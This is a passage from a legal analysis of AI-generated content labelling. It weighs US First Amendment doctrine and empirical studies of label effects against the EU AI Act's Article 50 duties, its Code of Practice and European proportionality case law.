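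Judge Leval dissented because he thought Vermont had substantial reasons for the law, including worries about human and animal health, the survival of small dairy farms and the manipulation of nature through biotechnology. He argued that the First Amendment protects commercial speech so that accurate information can flow, and that the majority had used it to help producers conceal a fact their customers reasonably wanted to know.

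An AI label also discloses a production method that may leave no visible trace in the product. *Amestoy* binds federal trial courts in New York, so New York should not defend its synthetic performer law just by saying that viewers want to know. The comparison with milk is weaker for realistic pictures, because milk from a treated cow is as good as any other milk, while an AI-made photograph of a flood is not evidence that a flood happened.

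A state can also strengthen its case by recording its reasons early. The Second Circuit considered only the interests Vermont had presented to the trial judge. When Vermont later required labels on genetically engineered food, its legislature recorded findings, including that manufacturers financed or ran most of the safety tests. A federal judge largely upheld that law, according to *District court largely upholds mandatory GE disclosures* (2015). Washington, by contrast, removed the findings from its AI bill.

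### How much proof each test demands

The modern standard of proof for commercial speech comes from *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida ban on accountants soliciting clients in person. A state must show that the harms it describes are real and that its rule will "in fact alleviate them to a material degree", and speculation is not enough. A year later, in *Ibanez v. Florida Department of Business and Professional Regulation*, the Court applied similar reasoning to a disclosure requirement. Florida wanted financial planners who advertised a particular credential to add that a private organisation had awarded it. The Court rejected this because Florida had not substantiated its claim that the public would otherwise be misled.

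For an AI label, the three main tests therefore demand different amounts of evidence:

- **Zauderer review** requires only a believable danger, but *Ibanez* and *NIFLA* show that a purely hypothetical one is not enough.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** requires evidence that unlabelled AI content causes a real problem and that the label makes a material difference. It does not require the label to solve the whole problem.
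- **Strict scrutiny** requires all of that, plus proof that measures less restrictive of speech would not do the job.

States sometimes fail at the first step. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit found too little evidence that companies routinely misled the public about their emissions. States that regulate election deepfakes have some evidence of harm, but less than their laws might suggest. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, notes a large literature "speculating about the harms" that deepfakes could do to society.

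*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade political deepfakes on 443 participants. The videos created false memories of invented scandals and, in some cases, reduced people's reported intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 per cent. That suggests the harm is real. But the videos were not consistently more effective than the same misinformation in plain text. A challenger could therefore object to the law's fit, meaning how closely the speech it covers matches the problem it is supposed to solve, and ask why the state regulates the videos but not the text.

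### Whether labels change belief and sharing

The most useful experiments on label wording are in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 7,579 Americans a social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Some people saw the post without a label, and others saw it with one of several labels in a small banner below the image. The researchers then asked how likely people were to share the post and, after a distracting task, whether they believed its main claim.

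Every label reduced belief. The table gives the size of the reduction in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| What the label told viewers | Date of experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | October 2023 | −0.14 |
| "False" | October 2023 | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | October 2023 | −0.27 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead | December 2023 | −0.28 |
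| Generated using AI, and could mislead | December 2023 | −0.34 |

A reduction of 0.14 is modest. If answers follow a bell curve, it moves a typical viewer from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. In both experiments, the "AI-Generated" label had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the post. The other three labels in the October experiment did reduce sharing intentions.

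Of the labels tested, "AI-generated" is the one a court would most readily accept as purely factual, but it had the smallest effect on belief. "Manipulated" worked better. However, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research showing that people correctly link "AI Generated" with AI but take "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. A state that chooses the more effective word therefore makes Zauderer review less likely.

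A state may not have to choose between a factual label and an effective one. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users a mix of real and AI-made images in April 2025. Belief that the pictured event had happened fell by 0.27 standard deviations with a label reading "AI-generated" and by 0.28 with one reading "Misleading". The comparison was not clean, because the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI in its smaller text, but it gives a state some evidence that the plain factual wording works just as well.

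How directly a label advances the state's interest depends on which interest the state asserts. Wittenberg and colleagues provide respectable evidence that the label "AI-generated" makes people doubt misleading images, but their results are closer to evidence against using it to slow the spread of misinformation. A challenger would add that the experiments measured stated intentions and not real sharing. Each person also saw only one post, and some admitted they had not noticed the label at first, so it could easily have less effect in a busy feed.

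### Whether labels make AI messages less persuasive

People can also read a label, believe it and still be persuaded by the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that the author was a human policy expert, and a third group nothing about the author.

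The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their support rose about as much as it did among people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, and the margin of error rules out an effect of more than about two points in either direction. The label had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

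Other experiments are less clear-cut. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on an article about a major policy proposal. The AI label made the article seem less accurate and reduced people's interest in the policy, but did not significantly affect support for it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, and another in which the penalty was minimal because the messages matched the reader's personality. Asking people how persuasive a message seems does not measure whether it changed their minds, which may explain part of the disagreement.

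This research would weaken a state's defense of a law requiring labels on AI-written political arguments if the law's purpose were to protect voters from persuasion. It does less damage to a law against deception. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, so a reader who found the argument convincing was misled, at most, about who wrote it. They also chose policies on which few people have firm views, and tested text, not images or video.

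### Viewers who know that a video is fake

Video raises a harder problem because watching someone confess is vivid. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official called John Carter apparently admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. The third used a video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake".

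In the second experiment, 86.5 per cent of people who saw the deepfake without a warning concluded from it that Carter was guilty, compared with 47.1 per cent of those who received the specific warning. Only 10.4 per cent reached that conclusion from a control version in which background noise hid the confession. The third experiment produced a similar fall, from 87.5 to 56 per cent. Even people who said they believed the warning often relied on the video, including more than half of them in the first experiment.

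The warning failed with about half the audience, but it also cut the number of misled people by more than a third. A court could focus on either result, but the second fits the law better because *Edenfield* requires only a material improvement. The experiments are limited, though, because some groups had fewer than 40 people, and participants judging a made-up story may have treated the video as part of the plot rather than as evidence.

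Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, confirmed the pattern on a larger scale, with two experiments of 1,250 people each. In the video, a deepfake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the video's influence on judgments of guilt but did not remove it. Even when a voiceover also said that the witness had fraud convictions, the video's effect fell by only about half. These warnings were stronger than any label a state is likely to require, because they appeared on their own for at least five seconds before the video and described the content as "likely to be false".

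The research on warnings also bears on less restrictive means. Challengers often say that a state should teach the public about deepfakes instead of compelling speech. Clark and Lewandowsky tested something similar, a general warning that deepfakes exist. It reduced belief in Carter's guilt about as much as the specific warning did, which helps the challengers. But it also made people who watched a genuine video of the confession less sure of his guilt. A state could reply that general warnings make people doubt true content as well as false, whereas a label is aimed at the fake.

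Another alternative is to let people correct fakes after they appear, but the evidence on that is also mixed. In a follow-up to the experiment with homemade deepfakes, participants showed no lasting, measurable change in their beliefs or memories after receiving an explanation. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on newer research in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to a candidate's reputation. A state could use that finding to answer Judge Mendez, who thought California had not shown that correction would fail. However, if a fake still influences people who know it is fake, the finding supports a ban at least as well as a label, and bans have done worse in court.

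### What labels do to true content

A label on misleading content can also affect how people see accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The label "AI-generated" made people think a headline was less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. People assumed that AI had done all the work. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reported similar results for images in political news posts, from two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels lowered belief in a post even when its claim was true.

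Höltervennhoff and colleagues looked more closely at what people do with a label. They asked 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-made images. In the groups that saw labels:

- people were better at rejecting false claims with AI-made images, though the gain was small (84.9 per cent correct with a label, 82.1 per cent without);
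- they were more likely to reject true claims illustrated with AI-made images; and
- they were more likely to accept false claims illustrated with human-made images.

Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have treated the label as a verdict on the claim, although it described only the picture. The Debrief reports that in one experiment with more than 400 readers of science posts, an AI label had the opposite effect on misinformation, making it more credible, and also reduced trust in correct information.

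For a court, these findings matter mainly to the question of how well a labelling law fits its purpose. A law meant to prevent deception fits poorly if it makes people doubt accurate posts. This objection is strongest against a blanket labelling rule, which would label large amounts of accurate content. It is much weaker against a rule that covers only realistic depictions of events that never happened, because few of those convey anything true that a label could lead people to doubt.

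The same findings show a burden on speakers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they were described as "AI-generated". An illustrator could cite these results to show that even a two-word label burdens her. But New York could also cite them to argue that if people value a picture less once they know that AI made it, the information matters to buyers, and the state's interest goes beyond satisfying their curiosity.

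A state can reduce a label's burden on speakers by letting them explain why they used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which people reacted better to an AI-made news image when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it gave a bare disclaimer. The publisher still lost some trust compared with using a photograph. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that users considered more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy, and that the added detail did not reduce engagement. That result favours longer, more precise labels, which would also be easier to defend as accurate but take up more of the speaker's space.

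### What people conclude when there is no label

When some images are labelled, people may assume the rest are real. To test this, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed each person in the labelled groups six AI-made images and labelled only three. The unlabelled images seemed slightly more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the label itself. The larger study of political news posts also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

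Whether this is a problem depends on which images benefit. In the German experiment, the gain was clear for genuine photographs, which deserve the extra trust. For unlabelled AI images, it was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers caution that they had too few participants to settle the question.

A challenger could still use this result to argue that a label does not directly advance the state's interest. The argument gets stronger as more AI content goes unlabelled, so a court would want to know how much is unlabelled.

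### How often labels reach viewers

Large platforms have promised for years to label AI content voluntarily. To test how well they do it, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. It reported the audit in March 2026 in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*.

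| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram did better than in Indicator's earlier audit, published in October 2025, which found correct labels on only 169 of 516 posts.

These figures only indirectly show how often provenance data survives uploading. A label can be missing because the AI tool never added the data, the data was lost on the way, or the platform did not act on it, and all three seem to happen. Meta's own AI tool did not appear to add Content Credentials, a widely used industry format for provenance data, although Meta helps to run the group behind the format. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, notes that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's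 tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, which shows that labelling can work when both the AI tool and the platform support it.

Hidden marks are therefore useful but unreliable. Data attached to a file can disappear when the file passes through a service that does not support the data's format. A watermark embedded in the picture tends to last longer, but a detector must be designed to find it. Neither helps with content from a tool that adds no mark. Public checking tools have similar gaps. In August 2026 Indicator looked for AI detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

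The German results allow a rough estimate of whether labelling still helps when platforms label few AI images. On a scale from zero to one, a label reduced an AI image's perceived authenticity by 0.091. At Instagram's rate, there are six unlabelled AI images for each labelled one. If each unlabelled image gains 0.011, the estimate for unlabelled AI images, the total gain of 0.066 is smaller than the reduction, and labelling still helps. If each gains 0.019, the average for all unlabelled images, the total is 0.114 and labelling does more harm than good. Neither figure is precise enough for a court to rely on, and the effect may change when labels are rarer than they were in the experiment. But a state's case would be much stronger if platforms labelled two-thirds of AI content, as LinkedIn did.

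Platforms can argue that a mandate is unnecessary because they already label content, and that voluntary labelling is a less restrictive means. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, and that Meta made AI disclosure mandatory in advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in June 2026. A state can reply that, in the audits, voluntary labelling missed most of the test posts on some of the largest services. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's act, told Indicator that companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

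### What a small error rate does to a million posts

A state might try to fill the gaps by making platforms run detection software on files that carry no provenance data. Even a good detector then produces many false labels, because most posts are genuine. Suppose that:

- a platform checks one million posts;
- 5 per cent of them are AI-made;
- the detector catches 90 per cent of the AI-made posts; and
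- it wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine ones.

These are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any real detector. They give the following result:

| | AI-made posts | Genuine posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Labelled "AI-generated" | 45,000 | 19,000 |
| Not labelled | 5,000 | 931,000 |

The platform would attach 64,000 labels, of which 19,000, or about 30 per cent, would be false. If only 1 per cent of the posts were AI-made, the same detector would correctly label 9,000 of them and wrongly label 19,800 genuine posts, so more than two-thirds of the labels would be false. The platform could set the detector to flag fewer genuine posts, but it would then miss more AI-made ones.

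False labels can mislead people. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the genuine video of Carter was a deepfake, the share who concluded from it that he was guilty fell from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. Such a mistake would benefit an official who had been filmed taking a bribe. People also seem slow to learn to discount unreliable labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mislabelled a third of the posts for one group of participants, who kept relying on the labels.

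The 19,000 false labels legally burden the people who posted genuine content and the platform that has to make the statements. Courts would probably prefer a law that relies on provenance data or on what the speaker knows, even though it misses more AI content. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state may address part of a problem, but courts do not readily excuse a rule that burdens speech unrelated to that problem.

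### Whether informing people is enough

States have a good reply to much of this evidence, which is that a label may be worth requiring because it gives people accurate information, even if they then believe, share and vote exactly as before. A shopper who reads a calorie count and buys the cake anyway still knows how many calories it has. On this view, the experiments on persuasion measure the wrong outcome, and the important figure from Gallegos and colleagues is the 95 per cent of people who believed the AI label. Wittenberg and colleagues also found that "AI-Generated" helped people understand how an image was made much better than "False" or "Misleading" did.

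The reply has support in *Zauderer* and in the Fifth Circuit's ruling on cigarette warnings, but it is much less certain to succeed under intermediate scrutiny. If the state's only interest is that people should know a fact, any label that states the fact will advance that interest and the test will rule nothing out, which is the result *Amestoy* was meant to prevent.

The solution is to identify a decision that the information helps someone make. A traveller choosing a hotel needs to know whether the photograph shows a real room, and an editor needs to know whether a picture of an explosion is evidence that one occurred. The information is useful to both even if they still book the room or run the story. It is harder to name such a decision for someone looking at an AI-made cartoon.

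A label must also inform people accurately, and many of the readers Altay and Gilardi tested took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had been involved. A state that justifies its law as a way to inform the public should therefore test the label's wording on ordinary readers before passing the law. Testing costs far less than litigation and would give the state its own evidence to put before a judge.

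## AI labelling duties and their legal limits in the European Union

The European Union tested a small "AI" icon on ordinary people in several member states before labelling duties took effect. People noticed every version of the icon, but versions that added a word such as "modified" were clearer, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The Commission, the EU's executive, offers the icon free to anyone who has to label a deepfake.

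The duty to label comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The duty also binds companies outside the EU that sell their AI systems in the EU or direct AI-made content at people there. European courts would ask whether the burden a label imposes is proportionate to its purpose, without first deciding whether the label is commercial speech.

### What Article 50 requires

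Article 50 puts some duties on providers and others on deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The table summarises the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*. (A further duty, to tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data, does not concern AI-generated content.)

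| Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI | The fact is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates content | Put a machine-readable mark in audio, images, video and text, and make the output detectable as AI-made | Standard editing; changes that do not substantially alter the user's material |
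| Deployer that makes a deepfake | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated it | Lighter duty for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works |
| Deployer that publishes AI-made text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated it | A person has reviewed the text, and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Each duty also has an exception for certain uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. The information must be clear and reach people no later than their first contact with the system or the content.

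#### Dealing with an AI

Chatbots, voice assistants and AI companions must disclose that they are AI unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the same duty to AI agents that make bookings or negotiate contracts. They add that an agent must disclose whom it is acting for, a requirement that Article 50 of the AI Act does not mention. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

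#### Marking the output

The marking duty requires hidden marks on nearly all AI-generated content. It covers a watercolour of a dragon as well as a fake news photograph, and it applies to free and open-source systems as well as commercial ones. Unlike California's AI Transparency Act, it also covers text.

The exceptions for editing resolve some hard cases about partly AI-made content. Using AI to remove a dust spot from a photograph or to translate an article does not trigger the duty. The duty does apply to summarising an article, cloning a voice, or inserting a person into a picture in a way that changes its meaning. The Commission also excludes source code, very short outputs such as single words, and some technical material that never leaves a company.

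#### Deepfakes

The AI Act defines deepfakes more broadly than everyday usage. They include AI-made images, audio and video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. On that reading, an AI-generated woman in a shampoo advertisement is a deepfake even if she resembles no real person.

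In the guidelines' examples, a video of mice arguing about cheese is not a deepfake, because nobody would take it for a recording. A real car in front of an AI-made landscape normally isn't a deepfake either, but an AI-made picture that makes a product look better than it is may count as one. In films, an AI-made background behind real actors needs no visible label, while a fully AI-generated actor or a digital recreation of a dead actor usually does.

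Deployers need a notice that people can see or hear without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. But many speakers fall outside this duty. A private person who posts a deepfake on social media is not a deployer unless the activity is professional, for example because it regularly earns money. A platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer either, nor is a company that commissions an advertisement but leaves the use of AI to its agency.

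Deployers must still disclose that an evidently satirical or artistic work is a deepfake, but they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission interprets this concession strictly. The audience must be able to see what kind of work it is, and if a deepfake is both creative and informative, the ordinary disclosure duty applies.

#### Text on matters of public interest

The duty to label AI-generated text covers subjects such as politics, public health and consumer safety. A newspaper that publishes an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council must label the summary unless an editor has reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The duty does not cover fantasy novels or most advertising copy.

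To qualify for the exception, the reviewer has to examine the substance, including the facts, and not just the spelling. The publisher must also make public who is responsible and how to contact them. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the review.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law known as the digital omnibus came into force on 27 July. The omnibus gave providers whose generative systems were already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection duty. That transition period is now over, and it never delayed the other duties. Deployers do not have to go back and label deepfakes they made before 2 August. They must label AI-generated text on matters of public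 interest if they publish it after that date, even if AI wrote it earlier.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. EU institutions can face fines of up to €750,000.

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model and those integrated into the largest platforms and search engines, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

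### The Code of Practice

Article 50 contains little detail on how to mark or label content. Independent experts supplied that detail in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026.

The first part of the Code is for providers. It normally requires them to use both digitally signed data attached to the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content, because every current marking technique has weaknesses. Ordinary text, which cannot carry attached data, needs only one technique. Text shorter than about 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) needs no watermark, because current methods cannot mark it reliably.

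Providers must also offer a free way to detect their marks. Those with fewer than one million monthly users may charge people who use an expensive tool very heavily, but not journalists, researchers or regulators. They may limit text watermark detection to verified experts, since the results can be misleading. Software that estimates whether an unmarked file is AI-made remains optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

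The second part sets out how deployers should label content. They can use the EU icon or an equivalent built around the letters "AI". The label must be noticeable without a click, but the Code sets no minimum size, unlike California's law on election deepfakes. In a video, the label should appear at the beginning, again after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio deepfake should normally start with a short spoken notice. For artistic and satirical works, the notice can appear beside the video or, at an exhibition or cinema, on a leaflet or ticket.

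The Code is voluntary. The law firm Morais Leitão (2026) reports that the Commission found it adequate on 8 July and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and authorities will focus on whether they follow it. However, the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate and should expect more requests for information.

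The signatory list published by the European Commission (2026) has 95 names for the providers' part and 192 for the deployers' part, with some organisations on both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' part. xAI, which is fighting California's training-data law, is not on the list. The deployers' signatories are more varied and include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites.

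### Complaints about the rules

Google signed the Code with reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), the company objects to adding complex rules while the technology is still developing, and warns that many overlapping labels could confuse people. Google has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but experiments on labels give some support to its concern about confusion, since many people treat "AI-generated" as a judgment about whether a claim is true. The Code's drafters wrote that the label concerns a work's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness, but viewers may not make that distinction.

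Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, notes that if someone strips the mark from a deepfake and spreads it on social media, it is unclear whether the provider, the platform or only the person who removed the mark is liable. Article 50 does not require platforms to preserve marks, and the Commission's guidelines and the Code only encourage them to. However, the separate Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure.

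The wording of Article 50 is also vague in places. Content counts as a deepfake only if it would falsely appear authentic "to a person", and the Commission says that person may be a child or someone with little digital experience, if such people are a foreseeable part of the audience. An advertiser therefore cannot decide whether to label a picture just by asking whether an ordinary adult would believe it. The rules for art are unclear too. The Code suggests disclosing a deepfake in a film's end credits, among other places, but Article 50 requires disclosure by the time the audience first sees the deepfake.

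Similar uncertainty helped defeat California's ban on deceptive election content in the United States, but it would probably be less damaging in Europe. A European law that limits a right must be clear enough for people to foresee how it applies, but courts accept general terms and expect businesses to take legal advice.

### How European courts test a labelling duty

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both protect people and companies that must label AI-generated content. The Charter guarantees freedom of expression in Article 11 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. Article 10 of the Convention, which a separate court in Strasbourg interprets, also protects freedom of expression. Article 11 of the Charter gives at least as much protection as the Convention does.

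None of these freedoms is absolute. Under the Charter, a limit is lawful if it meets the following conditions:

1. The law provides for it.
2. It respects the essence of the right, meaning that it leaves the core of the right intact.
3. It genuinely serves a public interest or protects other people's rights.
4. It is proportionate: suitable for its purpose, no more restrictive than necessary, and not excessive in relation to the benefit.

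This resembles intermediate scrutiny, but European judges usually give the legislature more room, especially over commercial information. They give it much less over political speech. They also attach less weight to a right not to speak. In *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012), the Strasbourg court said only that it did not rule out such a right under Article 10, whereas US courts have developed that right in case law since the flag-salute case of 1943.

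#### Tobacco packs

In 2014 the EU adopted a directive requiring warnings with colour pictures to cover 65 per cent of the front and back of every cigarette pack. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco challenged the directive in an English court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. The companies relied on freedom of expression and proportionality, among other grounds, as *Different Arguments Lead to the Same Result* recounts. The Court upheld the directive in *Philip Morris Brands SARL v Secretary of State for Health* (2016).

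Two separate arguments in the ruling matter for AI labels. The companies' main claim about freedom of expression concerned a ban on certain statements on the pack, even accurate ones, such as claims that a product is natural or less harmful than others. The Court accepted that this freedom covered such commercial information and that the ban interfered with it. But it found that the ban left the essence of the right intact because it controlled only the labelling of one kind of product. It also found the ban proportionate because protecting people from a harmful and addictive product outweighed the companies' interest in making those statements.

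The Court reviewed the size and layout of the warnings under the general principle of proportionality. It gave the legislature broad discretion and would find a measure unlawful only if it was manifestly inappropriate. International guidelines recommended large pictorial warnings, and the Court held that the EU had not gone further than necessary. It did not analyse the warnings as compelled speech, so it never had to decide whether a picture can be purely factual, as American courts did in their tobacco cases.

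The ruling gives limited support for AI labels. The Court allowed a mandatory warning to cover most of a product's surface, but it relied heavily on the danger of smoking. A government defending a large AI label would have no comparable danger to cite.

#### Mineral water

*Neptune Distribution* (2015) is a closer comparison for AI labels because it did not involve a deadly product. The company sold two sparkling mineral waters, Saint-Yorre and Vichy Célestins. The company stressed on its labels how little table salt the waters contained, and compared Saint-Yorre favourably with milk. The waters contained a lot of sodium, but mostly as sodium bicarbonate. In February 2009 a French regional authority ordered the company to remove the claims.

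France's highest administrative court wondered whether EU law stopped distributors from using information that was "nonetheless correct", according to the Court of Justice's press release. There was no scientific proof that sodium bicarbonate raised blood pressure the way table salt does.

The Court upheld the restrictions. Even an accurate statement about table salt could mislead shoppers if it suggested that the water was low in sodium. The company could still describe its product in other ways, so the essence of its rights was intact. According to Judging the Charter's *Training Materials*, written for judges, the restrictions served to protect consumers and ensure accurate information, and were also a precaution because nobody could rule out a health risk from large amounts of sodium in any form.

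American courts have protected companies from compulsory warnings on the ground that a true statement can mislead, as in the glyphosate case. In *Neptune*, the Court used the same idea in the government's favour. It also weighed consumers' interest in good information against the company's rights, rather than treating that interest only as a reason the state had to prove.

*Lidl v Freistaat Sachsen* (2016), unlike those two cases, involved a simple duty to state a fact. The supermarket chain Lidl challenged EU rules that required a price label on each pack of fresh poultry. The Court upheld the requirement after considering the freedom to conduct a business rather than a right to stay silent, whereas a US court would have started with *Zauderer*.

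### Two duties under the European and American tests

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on Article 50, so what follows is a prediction from these cases.

#### A provider's hidden mark

A company that sells an image generator could argue that the marking duty is disproportionate. Marking costs money and can slow the system down, so the duty interferes with the freedom to conduct a business. Any interference with the company's expression is slight, because nobody sees the mark.

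The duty has a basis in law, leaves the company free to sell its product, and serves the public interest in reducing deception. The company's best argument would be that the duty is not suitable for that aim, since people can remove marks and many platforms ignore them. But a measure can be suitable without being perfect, and a court would probably find that marks help often enough.

The marking duty would very probably survive a challenge on necessity. The company could argue that marking every picture of a dragon is excessive because only realistic pictures deceive people. But a system cannot easily predict which pictures will mislead, and Article 50 requires only what is technically feasible, taking costs into account.

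A US court would probably reach the same result for images, though the legal reasoning is less certain. It would likely apply intermediate scrutiny, as with California's mark, and the dragon example would be a bigger problem under that test. The duty to mark text would be more vulnerable than the duty to mark images, because the evidence of deception is weaker and the watermark is less reliable.

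In the United States, a hobbyist who gives away an AI system would have a stronger case against mandatory labels than a company would. Article 50 also covers systems given away for free, but the Commission exempts people who publish only an open-source component, such as a model that is not a complete system. That exemption avoids much of the dispute over whether regulating software restricts the sharing of code.

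#### A satirist's deepfake

If the Babylon Bee published its mock travel advertisement, with the AI-made judge, for readers in Ireland, it would be a deployer because it is a professional publisher. Because the video is evidently satire, the Bee could put the "AI" icon beside it without changing the joke.

The Bee could still argue that the notice is unnecessary. The lighter duty applies only when the audience can see that the work is satire, and that audience is the least likely to be deceived. The EU could reply that satirists often use genuine recordings, so viewers may recognise a joke and still not know whether the judge really said the words.

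A European court would examine this duty more strictly than the one for hidden marks, because political satire has strong protection under the Convention. The court could not simply rely on the broad discretion the legislature had over tobacco. But the burden is small, the deployer chooses the placement, and the notice does not stop anyone from publishing. The duty would probably survive in general, though a court could still find a particular demand, such as an icon over the judge's face, excessive.

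In the United States, the same duty would probably face strict scrutiny and fail. Judges in California and Hawaii have rejected compulsory labels on satire. Placing the notice outside the frame would help the state defend the duty, but perhaps not enough for it to survive.

#### Doctrine or drafting

Some of the differences between the two systems would disappear if a US state copied the EU's wording. Others would remain.

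| Example | Under EU law | If a US state required a visible label | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel's invented sea view | Label required, and lawful | Probably lawful under Zauderer review | No real difference |
| A cartoon sun in the hotel's advertisement | No visible label | Doubtful under intermediate scrutiny | Drafting |
| A private person's deepfake on social media | No duty on the person | Probably unlawful | Drafting |
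| The Bee's satirical video | Notice beside the video, probably lawful | Probably unlawful | Doctrine |
| An AI-written article on politics that nobody reviewed | Label required, probably lawful | Probably unlawful | Doctrine |

The last example is the least certain. A news article normally has full First Amendment protection, so *Riley* would apply. But a state could argue that a publisher who never read the article expressed nothing through it. No US court appears to have decided that question.

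### Labels on political advertising

The EU also requires its own version of the "paid for by" notice under Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Every political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as one, names the sponsor and, where relevant, shows which election or law it concerns and whether the sponsor targeted it at particular people. The label must also lead to a longer notice with details such as how much the sponsor paid. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. The regulation does not cover opinions expressed in a personal capacity.

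This regulation requires sponsors who target people using their personal data to disclose whether AI helped choose the audience. It does not require them to disclose that AI made the pictures, which Article 50 covers. If Dan Bartel's committee mailed French voters its AI-made picture of a candidate with a pride flag, it would have to name itself under this regulation and probably disclose the use of AI under Article 50.

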